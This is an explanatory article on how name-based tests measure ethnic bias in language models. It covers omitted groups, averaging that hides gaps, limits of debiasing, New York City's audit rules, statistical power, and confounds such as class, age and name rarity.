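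GPT-4.1 Nano put a foreign character in the weaker role less than half as often as the older models did. It did so in 1.4 percent of its American stories, compared with about 3.6 percent of the 250,000 stories by the older models that had a weaker role. However, 21 stories are too few for a precise estimate, and the newer model's prompts also said "from the United States" instead of "American". Nguyen and colleagues argue that the change of model made little difference, but they compare the 1.4 percent with 1.8 percent, which is the share of all 500,000 of the older models' stories, including the half that had no weaker role.

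Models don't favor White or Western names in every kind of writing. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) studied the author names in academic references that three models made up. Software sorted the surnames into 12 ethnic categories, including Chinese, Indian, Korean, Vietnamese and Middle Eastern, and the proportions were close to those among real authors in a database of 1.9 million papers. The task probably explains much of the contrast with the stories, since academic authors come from all over the world. But the 12 categories include no African American, Native American or Pacific Islander group, so the result doesn't show whether the models left those authors out.

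Results also depend on the language of the prompt. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), publishing on the research site of the AI-testing company Giskard, collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. They found that harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and were often about groups that face prejudice where the language is spoken. An English test with American categories could therefore find little bias in a model that writes hostile stories about a local minority when prompted in another language.

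## How can leaving out a group change the conclusion?

Leaving out a group can lead to a wrong conclusion when someone applies a test's result to people the test didn't cover, even if the result is right for the groups it includes. This can happen in four ways: treating a Black-White comparison as a measure of racial bias in general, treating a gender gap between White names as the gap for everyone, averaging gaps that cancel each other out, and declaring a model fixed after correcting it only for the tested groups.

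### Treating a Black-White gap as racial bias in general

Suppose a model shortlists 50 percent of applicants with White names, 50 percent of those with Black names and 38 percent of those with Native American names. A test with only Black and White names would find no gap. Reporting that the model treated those two sets of names equally would be accurate, but reporting "no racial bias" would miss the 12-percentage-point gap for Native American names.

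In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models judge invented college and job applications with Asian, Black, Latino and White names. On the job applications, LLaMA 3.2 favored Asian and Latino names over Black and White ones. The largest gap, more than 25 percentage points, was between Asian and White names, so a test with only Black and White names couldn't have measured it.

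The other model, Gemma, showed a different pattern. In one set of college applications, it admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names, 58 percent with Asian names, 51.75 percent with Latino names and 49.75 percent with Black names. A test of only Black and White names would have found the widest gap, but applying its result to Asian applicants would have exaggerated their disadvantage. Researchers can't know in advance which of these patterns a model will follow.

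Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that made the models' decisions differ by race so they could study the cause. Their results show that such gaps are possible, but not how common they are.

### Treating one group's gender gap as everyone's

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers who screen applicants with automated tools to publish a summary of a recent bias audit. *The Rules of the City of New York* illustrate the calculations with a made-up employer. These are some of the employer's selection rates:

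| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.2 percent | 51.2 percent | +1.0 points |
| Hispanic or Latino | 43.9 percent | 43.2 percent | +0.7 points |
| Black | 42.0 percent | 45.7 percent | −3.7 points |
| Asian | 52.0 percent | 45.8 percent | +6.2 points |
| All applicants | 48.0 percent | 47.0 percent | +1.0 points |

An auditor who looked only at White applicants would find that men have an advantage of 1 point. Men's advantage is six times as large among Asian applicants, and among Black applicants women have the advantage. The WEAT gender test, C6, uses mostly European American names, so a researcher who relies on it gets little more than the equivalent of the result for White applicants.

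A test can show whether the gender gap differs between groups only if it has men's and women's names for each group and enough data. The example has 321 Asian men and 295 Asian women, and with real groups of that size a gap of 6.2 points could easily be due to chance.

### Averaging gaps that cancel out

The gap for all applicants in the table is also 1.0 points, because the gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Someone who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that White applicants are typical and that race doesn't affect the gender gap.

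The same thing can happen with race. Suppose a model shortlists 50 percent of White applicants, 56 percent of Asian applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, again with invented figures. If there are equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants, the model shortlists 50 percent of minority applicants overall, the same rate as for White applicants.

The simplest solution is to publish a separate result for each group. If a single number is necessary, it should be one in which gaps can't cancel out, such as the difference between the highest and lowest rates (12 points here). Nguyen and Tan use the standard deviation of a model's decisions on the same application with names from different groups, which is zero only if every decision is the same. But neither number shows which group is at a disadvantage.

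### Calling a model fixed

Suppose a model shortlists 60 percent of White applicants, 50 percent of Black applicants and 45 percent of Native American applicants. The developer adjusts it until the rate for Black applicants reaches 60 percent, then repeats the original test and finds no gap. If the adjustment had no effect on Native American applicants, their rate is still 45 percent. The remaining gap of 15 points is larger than the one the developer removed. (These figures are invented too.)

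The adjustment might also have helped Native American applicants, depending on how the model represents the groups internally. In an invented example, the model represents each name as two numbers, which average (0.2, 0.1) for White names, (0.8, 0.1) for Black names and (0.2, 0.7) for Asian names. A developer who compares only Black and White names might erase the first number, because it is the only one that differs between them. The remaining number averages 0.1 for both White and Black names but 0.7 for Asian names, so the model can no longer distinguish Black names from White ones but can still treat Asian names differently.

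Real models use thousands of numbers, so only an experiment can show whether a correction carries over. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) came fairly close to running one in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, where they applied four correction methods to ten models. Two of the methods compare the model's internal vectors for pairs of phrases such as "Black person" and "White person", find the main direction in which the vectors differ and remove it while the model runs. The researchers then scored the models on StereoSet, whose race items cover many other groups.

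Corrections aimed at race lowered the average combined score for race by 1.70 points instead of raising it, and lowered the score for professions by 3.20 points. Across all the subjects, a correction significantly improved its target score in only 20.6 percent of cases and significantly worsened the score for another subject in 31.5 percent.

This is only indirect evidence about untested ethnic groups. The race average includes the two methods that didn't use the Black-White phrases, and the combined score also falls when a model's language gets worse. Chand and colleagues don't give separate results for Black, Arab or Hispanic people, so some groups could have benefited while others fared worse.

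Nguyen and Tan corrected their models using all four groups of names. They located the part of Gemma's internal vectors that carried information about race, then replaced each applicant's values in that part with the average across applicants. These are the admission rates before and after:

| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.00 percent | 49.75 percent | 51.75 percent | 62.00 percent |
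| After | 59.50 percent | 62.75 percent | 61.75 percent | 57.50 percent |

The difference between the highest and lowest rates fell from 12.25 to 5.25 points, but the order of the groups changed, and White applicants now had the lowest rate. The correction also worked when Nguyen and Tan applied it to hiring. It failed when they presented the same kind of college application as a bulleted list. The gaps between groups were then small only because Gemma rejected about 95 percent or more of the applicants in every group.

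When the prompt stated the applicant's race, a correction based on names also had little effect that was specific to race. Before the correction, Gemma admitted 18.75 percent of applicants described as White and 57 percent of those described as Black. The correction narrowed this gap considerably, but so did a cruder method that averaged everything in the same layer of the model.

Reducing one kind of bias can also worsen others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training models to reduce gender bias made them less fair about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability when questions didn't contain enough information to answer them.

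None of these three studies built a correction from Black and White names alone and then tested it on names from a third group, so it is unknown whether such a correction would help, harm or not affect Asian, Native American or Middle Eastern people. Nguyen and Tan's materials would suit this experiment because they include 100 names for each of four groups. A researcher could locate the race information using only the Black and White names, then check the results for the Asian and Latino names.

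### Does revising the word sets make a difference?

Husse and Spitz note that the gender tests exclude Asian Americans. In the same passage, they describe problems with two other tests, revise those two and find that the scores barely change. They conclude that using the original word sets is reasonable. Since the revisions were to other tests, this result doesn't show that leaving out groups is harmless.

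But the two tests they revised are about disease and disability. In the disease test, they mark two added attribute words, "transitory" and "lasting", which bring each list from seven words to eight. In the disability test, the marked words are personality traits such as "youthful" and "boyish". They did not add Asian American names to any test, so their result can't show what would happen if they had.

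Even adding a few names might not show whether a model is biased against Asian American women. C6 has eight women's names. If a researcher replaced one with Mei, and Mei's association score was 0.08 lower than the original name's, the average for women would fall by only 0.01. The test's overall result would hardly change, although the model treated Mei very differently. Measuring bias against Asian American women requires a separate set of their names.

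### What a two-group test can establish

A test with only Black and White names can still be the right choice. Employers in the United States have a long history of discrimination against Black applicants, and it is a clear question whether a model repeats it. Researchers have already checked how Americans perceive many of these names. With only two groups, they can use more names for each. If they take the names from an experiment with human employers, they can compare the models with those employers.

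The hiring study by Bone and colleagues has all of these advantages. It reuses the names from Kline and colleagues' experiment with human employers. Bone and colleagues tested ten models, each in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions. They gave each version 121,600 prompts covering 76 occupations.

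In the experiment with human employers, Black applicants were about 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a callback than White applicants. The models instead tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants. Both studies used the same names, so the names can't explain this contrast, but the jobs and the applications were different.

Bone and colleagues mainly asked whether the same people would be rejected everywhere if many employers used language models. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6 percent of applicants by this measure, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 percent. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications. Post-trained models are better at matching applicants to jobs, so they reject more of the same people.

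Age explained most of the differences between demographic groups. The post-trained models systematically excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones. Post-training seemed to make models more favorable to Black applicants, but the change was close to zero when two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, were left out.

The study didn't need more ethnic groups to reach these useful findings, but its exclusion rates of 12.2 to 21.7 percent apply only to Black and White men and women in two age ranges. Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits what they can conclude about other races. If most of the models shared a bias against Arab names, for instance, one employer after another could reject Arab applicants, and this study could not have detected it.

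### How much does it cost to add groups?

Two groups allow one comparison. Seven groups allow 7 × 6 ÷ 2, or 21, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. If a model treated all seven groups identically and the 21 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the common significance threshold of 5 percent would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66 percent. (Comparisons that share a group aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be somewhat different.)

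The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 21 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0024, so only larger gaps count as significant. Adding groups also leaves fewer answers for each group if the total is fixed. The table assumes that a researcher collects 1,400 yes-or-no answers, divides them equally between the groups and gets "yes" about half the time. The last column gives the smallest gap that the test would detect in four out of five attempts.

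| Design | Answers per group | Comparisons | Threshold | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 700 | 1 | 0.05 | 7.5 points |
| Seven groups, six of them compared with White | 200 | 6 | 0.0083 | 17 points |
| Seven groups, every pair | 200 | 21 | 0.0024 | 19 points |

More than half of the loss in sensitivity comes from dividing the answers among more groups. With 200 answers per group, the smallest detectable gap would be 14 points even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing every group only with White names helps a little, but then the test doesn't directly compare, say, Black and Asian names.

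This is a serious obstacle in an experiment with human employers, because every answer requires a separate application. Additional answers are easy to collect from language models. About 9,400 answers would be enough to detect a gap of 7.5 points between any two of the seven groups, and Bone and colleagues collected almost 13 times as many for each version of each model. Their final run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. With seven ethnic groups instead of two, each applicant would need 28 versions instead of eight, and the run would take about 84 hours.

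The harder part is finding suitable names, because extra answers can't make up for a short list.

### New York City's 2 percent rule

Small groups cause the same problem in the New York audits, even though these use real applicants instead of invented ones. An auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. In the city's example, the employer selected 43.6 percent of Black applicants and 51.7 percent of White applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

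New York City allows auditors to skip the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The city added this exception in the final version of the rule, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still report the category's number of applicants and selection rate. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio, which they can't do for a group absent from a name list.

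Native Americans make up 1.6 percent of the applicants in the city's example, so an auditor could leave them out. Native American women have the lowest ratio in the example, 0.789, and the only one below 0.8, which American employers have long used as a rule-of-thumb warning level. But the employer selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A number this unstable is weak evidence of discrimination, so there is a good statistical reason to allow auditors to leave out such a small group.

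Because the limit is a percentage, a group can fall below it however many applicants it has. Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If the combined data covered 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, about 1,600 would be Native American, more than enough for a reliable ratio. They would still make up 1.6 percent of the data, so the auditor could leave out their ratio. A minimum number of applicants would solve this better than a minimum share.

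The example also has no Middle Eastern category, so no one could calculate a separate rate for Middle Eastern applicants. It leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, about six times the number of Native Americans.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, states that auditors may not use software to infer anyone's race. This prevents the errors that programs make when they guess race from names, but the audit then depends on how many applicants report their race. The law doesn't require employers to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

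### When is an omission a harm?

Leaving out a group is a measurement fault when the conclusion includes people the test left out. The researcher can correct it by adding the group or narrowing the conclusion. An omission can also harm the group, for instance by making its members seem not to exist or not to matter, a harm researchers call erasure.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that an absence alone doesn't establish erasure. In one of their examples, a news summary reports that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", although the article makes clear that police officers shot and killed him. The wording plays down the officers' role, a clearer summary was possible, and news reports have often played down police violence in this way. If the article hadn't mentioned who fired, the summary couldn't have been expected to include it.

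Their definition has six parts. Liu and colleagues apply it mainly to the output of language systems, but they note that choices made while designing a system can also erase people. Here is how the definition might apply to a gender test with only European American names:

- **Target:** Native American women.
- **Object of analysis:** The test's list of women's names.
- **Base knowledge:** What the list should reflect, in this case women in the United States.
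- **Background conditions:** A history of leaving Native Americans out of statistics or counting them under "Other".
- **Alternative:** A list that includes Native American women's names.
- **De-emphasis:** The absence of those names from a test that is supposed to cover women in general.

The case is weaker for C3, because its description makes clear that it compares only European American and African American names. A researcher who reports the result as a comparison of these two groups makes no measurement error. But if nearly every test compares only these two groups, Native Americans may go untested for years even though each study describes its results accurately.

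Adding a group to a list doesn't necessarily end the harm. An "Asian" word set with only Chinese and Japanese names still leaves out Hmong Americans. Liu and colleagues also cite a warning that adding categories to a dataset can't by itself correct unequal power between groups.

None of the studies described here shows that leaving a group out of bias tests has caused models to treat that group worse. To show this, a study would need to compare models whose developers included the group in their tests with similar models whose developers left it out, and measure how each treats the group.

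## How much of a difference between names is due to ethnicity?

Ethnicity usually explains only part of the difference in how a model treats two names, and few name-based tests can show how much. Replacing Emily with Lakisha changes the person's likely ethnicity, but it can also change the age and social class a reader imagines, and it replaces a common name with a rare one. Any difference between the names other than ethnicity is a confound. If a model treats the two names differently, the cause could be ethnicity, a confound or both.

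### What else a name signals

Gender and age are the easiest confounds to check because Social Security records count the boys and girls who received each name each year. Social class is harder to check because the class a name suggests depends partly on what people believe about the name.

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. New York birth records supplied the race and education of the mothers who had chosen each one. DaQuan and Jabari are equally distinctive by race, since about 92 percent of the children with either name had Black mothers. But 57 percent of the mothers who chose Jabari had some college education, compared with 13 percent of those who chose DaQuan. This difference affected how well people recognized the names:

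| Education of the mothers who chose the name | Black names recognized as Black | White names recognized as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8 percent | 64.0 percent |
| Middle half | 76.8 percent | 73.2 percent |
| Highest quarter | 59.5 percent | 75.7 percent |

(Some respondents saw a first name with a surname typical of another group, which lowered the White figures in particular.)

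A researcher who keeps only the names most often recognized as Black or White will therefore tend to get Black names from less educated families and White names from more educated ones, so making the racial signal clearer can also widen the class difference.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys, covering 11,530 people and 1,000 full names, which found that Americans infer class from names. On average, respondents guessed that people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. When one survey also stated the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than those with White names, but the gap was much smaller for Ivy League degrees.

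Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on their résumés. Both results could be right, because a résumé lists education and past jobs, which leaves employers less need to guess class from a name, whereas the survey respondents were answering a direct question about class. Class is therefore probably a bigger confound in a prompt with only a name than in a test with full résumés.

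Models also differ in how often they associate Black names with lower status. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks, people made this association 56 percent of the time. The rate for models ranged from zero to 93 percent, so the same list of names can strongly suggest class to one model and not at all to another.

Religion can be just as hard to separate from ethnicity. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) had models guess the religious group of Lebanese voters. Gemini 3 Flash identified 86 percent of Shia Muslims and 77 percent of Maronite Christians, but only 12 percent of Roman Catholics. If a model treats applicants named Hussein worse than applicants named Greg, it may be reacting to Arab ethnicity, to Islam or to both.

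A first name can also suggest how long a family has lived in a country. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, had GPT-4o-mini predict students' school math scores from 45,000 combinations of first names and surnames. Some combinations paired a White first name with a surname from another group. These are the average predictions:

| Surname | Boys, first name from the same group | Boys, White first name | Girls, first name from the same group | Girls, White first name |
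|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Indian | 83.2 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Hispanic | 80.8 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Thai | 80.8 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.3 |

The columns with White first names best isolate the effect of ethnicity, because all four groups share the same first names, which suggest the same ages, classes and genders. Changing only the surname moved the boys' average by about 3 points, while changing only the first name moved an average by up to about 2 points. The model may have treated a White first name as a sign of an established family, but the new first name also makes the person's ethnicity less clear.

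These differences are small compared with how unstable the predictions are. Boys with White first names and surnames averaged 81.2 in this comparison and 84.7 in another part of the study. The study also tested only one model, and its only Southeast Asian names were Thai.

Some names evoke one famous person. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord) found that models completed "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, which suggests that the completions reflected training text about Donald Trump rather than about people named Donald in general.

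### Comparing gender, age, popularity and race

Bhetwal and colleagues at the University of Maryland compared four of these signals directly. They gave models a sentence such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion" and asked which of two first names fit best. The names had the same gender but came from different decades in half the rounds, and had different genders but came from the same decade in the rest. The paper's abstract mentions six models, but its results cover five, with 60,000 responses from each.

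The table converts the study's estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means a feature doubles the odds of the model choosing a name, a ratio of 1 means it has no effect, and a ratio below 1 means it lowers the odds.

| Model | Listed first | Female | Older | More popular | Whiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 | 22.08 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 10.54 | 1.63 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
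| Llama 3.1 | 2.49 | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 | 4.77 | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral | 3.34 | 2.20 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

On average, gender influenced the models most, followed by age, popularity and race, though age and popularity influenced Phi more than gender did. Bhetwal and colleagues write that all the models favored whiter names, but the estimates for Llama and Gemma show a slight preference in the opposite direction after accounting for gender, age and popularity.

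The study's design made race the factor least likely to show an effect. All the names were popular, so few would be as distinctive as Lakisha or DaQuan, and the sentences were written to suggest age or gender, not ethnicity. Race ranked last, but this is weak evidence that it matters little in tests with more distinctive names.

A name's position affected the answers more than any characteristic of the name, so the answers depend heavily on the format. Young and Matthews describe a similar result from Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested hiring, lending and medical decisions with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking applicants changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

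### Rare names and split names

Models process text in units called tokens, and many rare names take several. How a name is split depends on the model. Nancy is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2, "N" and "ancy". A model could therefore treat Nichelle differently from Nancy because it has rarely processed Nichelle, or because it splits Nichelle into several tokens.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, measured how unevenly this affects groups. They labeled 3,757 American first names by gender and most common race, then counted them in text like that used to train four models. These are their results for BERT and Wikipedia:

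| Group | Men's names kept as one token | Women's names kept as one token | Median uses, men's names | Median uses, women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62 percent | 31 percent | 28,455 | 5,968 |
| Black | 56 percent | 8 percent | 21,857 | 1,566 |
| Asian | 33 percent | 22 percent | 10,102 | 5,660 |
| Hispanic | 33 percent | 12 percent | 8,384 | 3,372 |

A test that compares White men with Black women thus compares mostly whole, common names with mostly split, rare ones.

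Wolfe and Caliskan also checked whether rarer minority names lie closer to unpleasant words. In BERT, the correlation between a name's frequency and its pleasantness was 0.49 with the WEAT's 25-word lists, but about zero with its 8-word lists. In the other three models, it ranged from −0.14 to 0.23. The effect of a name's rarity can therefore be mistaken for prejudice in some versions of a test but not others.

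Their paper also reported that the vectors for rare names vary less from sentence to sentence, which means the model makes less use of the context. They attributed this to overfitting, or learning too much from a few examples. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) acknowledged that a coding error had made one of the two measurements behind that explanation wrong. The correction doesn't affect the figures for tokens or pleasantness.

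*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) showed how the rarity of names can distort a WEAT. The researchers made word vectors from tweets for each of 214 American metropolitan areas and ran the Black-White name test on them. Areas with higher scores also had more anti-Black bias on the IAT, with a correlation of 0.23. But after the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the association fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

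This is probably because people use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, and word vectors tend to group words of similar frequency. A rare name can therefore end up near unpleasant words even if nobody wrote anything unpleasant about people with that name. This doesn't prove that rarity explains the original WEAT result of 1.41, which came from different vectors and a list without the rarest names.

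In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) held ethnicity and token count fixed in turn to separate their effects. They put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about social situations, where the name shouldn't affect the answer. For each name, they recorded how often BERT chose wrong answers containing a particular word, such as "violent". This gave each name a profile of 736 rates. They then tested whether a name's profile could be used to tell which of two groups it belonged to, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

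When every name was a single token, the profiles of Black women's names and White women's names separated perfectly, so token count can't explain the whole difference. Black women's names with one token also differed from those with three, so ethnicity can't explain all of it either. The results were weaker for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Retraining BERT on examples with an even mix of names did little to reduce the differences, which suggests that they came mainly from its original training.

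The experiment shows that both factors matter, but not how much each contributes, because a tiny difference can separate two groups perfectly if it is consistent. The names weren't matched on class or age, so the remaining difference between Black and White names may partly reflect class and age.

Later results are mixed. Bhetwal and colleagues found no visible link between a name's token count and how often a model chose it, though they judged this from a chart and used only popular names. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) reports that models answered questions about Arabic names and other terms best when the terms were moderately common, and had trouble with both rare and very common ones. One possible cause is that many Arabic names are also ordinary words, such as Karim, which means "generous".

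Most of these confounds affect minority names more. Many kinds of families use a common name like Emily. To signal a small group as clearly, researchers have to choose names that few people outside it have, and these are usually rare and often tied to one religion, class or generation. They may also represent only a small part of the group. Gaddis calculated that 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did.

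### Are names valid evidence of ethnicity?

Gautam and colleagues argue that names are poor evidence of anyone's identity. Only the person can say what their ethnicity is, so researchers can't know how often they guess wrong unless they ask. Error rates from one population don't apply to another, and the errors fall mostly on groups such as Black, Filipino and Middle Eastern people. Leaving out ambiguous names doesn't solve the problem, because it changes who is in the data. Gautam and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that studies can include everyone only if they stop using names to infer an individual's race or gender.

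The reply is that a bias test doesn't involve real people, so a researcher who invents an applicant named Jamal Washington can't misidentify his ethnicity. The test depends only on what the model associates with the name, just as the job-application experiments depended on how employers perceived names.

Gautam and colleagues accept much of this. They consider it acceptable to study what models associate with names, and "marginally acceptable" to draw wider conclusions from invented people, but they reject conclusions about real people whose identity the researcher has only guessed. The dispute is therefore mostly about how to word a result. "The model rated these names lower" is safer than "the model rated Black people lower". *Bias in the Tails*, the study of résumé summaries, does this by describing racial labels as shorthand for what a name signals.

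But the reply works only if the model connects the name with the group. Dasanaike provides the best evidence that some models can. He gave models the names and counties of voters in Florida and North Carolina and compared the models' answers with the race the voters had reported. The standard method of inferring race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a surname with the racial makeup of the person's area.

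The paper's summary gives an accuracy of up to 84.7 percent for models and 68.2 percent for the standard method, but these figures come from different samples. The 84.7 percent is for 300 Florida voters, and the standard method scored 79.8 percent on the same people. On the main sample of 10,000 Florida voters, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.8 percent against 68.2 percent. The model's advantage also varied by group:

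| Voters' reported race | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4 percent | 90.6 percent | 86.8 percent |
| Black | 81.7 percent | 48.9 percent | 48.8 percent |
| Hispanic | 92.3 percent | 91.4 percent | 88.8 percent |
| Asian | 72.8 percent | 51.2 percent | 48.5 percent |

Gemini still scored 82.8 percent without the county but only 69.7 percent with the surname alone, so the first name supplied much of the information. This is a good reason to use full names in a bias test.

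The result shows that a capable model has learned strong links between names and race. But the prompt directly required the model to name a race, so the result doesn't show that the model uses those links when it scores a résumé. When other models were given an ordinary request for advice and an "Unknown" option, they seldom guessed that users with Black names were Black. The ability to infer race also isn't evidence of discrimination.

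The comparison also provides little evidence about the groups that name lists usually omit, because its sample included only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, in equal numbers. In Costa Rica, where 2.4 percent of people are Indigenous according to the census, Gemini labeled only 0.2 percent of a sample of voters as Indigenous. Gemini also misidentified nearly one in five Black voters in Florida, so its accuracy doesn't remove the objection to labeling real people by their names.

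### Controls that help

The most direct way to separate ethnicity from class is to vary both. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) does this for gender and class, using Spanish-language names that signal high or low status. Here is the same design for race and class, with invented shortlisting rates:

| Names | From less educated families | From more educated families |
|---|---|---|
| White | 52 percent | 60 percent |
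| Black | 47 percent | 55 percent |

A test that compared White names from more educated families with Black names from less educated ones would measure a gap of 13 percentage points. Comparing names from similarly educated families shows that race accounts for 5 of those points and class for the other 8.

The 13-point difference is the better measure of harm to people with names like DaQuan, because they face all of it, whatever its cause. The 5-point difference measures how much the model reacts to race once class is equal.

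Researchers can use birth records to match names on age, and counts from a large collection of text to match them on frequency, provided they exclude uses of the name as an ordinary word. They have to count tokens separately for every model they test. Matching on everything at once may leave too few names for a small group. In that case, they can keep more names and adjust for the differences statistically, as Bhetwal and colleagues did for gender, age and popularity.

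Using many names per group keeps one unusual name from deciding the result. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing advice, rotates 36 first names through 150 scenarios. But a longer list doesn't remove a confound that most of its names share. For example, 40 Black names from less educated families would still differ in class from 40 White names from more educated ones.

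Researchers also need to check whether people associate the names with the intended group. In the survey by Gaddis, for 20 of the 80 Black first names, fewer than 75 percent of respondents recognized the name as Black, even with a typically Black surname. Overall, recognition of Black first names was 75.0 percent without a surname, 82.5 percent with a Black surname and 66.5 percent with a White one.

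Checking the names with people doesn't replace checking them with the model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* asked every model it tested to classify the names, and all of them gave the intended groups. It is best to ask in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't draw attention to race during the test, and to ask about age and class as well.

Finally, researchers should publish the result for every name, because a group average can hide the cause of a gap. Crabtree and colleagues found that people's guesses about income for Lakisha and Guadalupe differed clearly from the averages for Black and Hispanic names. Both names are in Young and Matthews's pain test, which has only two women's names for each group. If a model rated Guadalupe Garcia differently from Maria Hernandez, the average for Hispanic women would hide the difference. With separate results, readers could see that ethnicity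 alone doesn't explain it.
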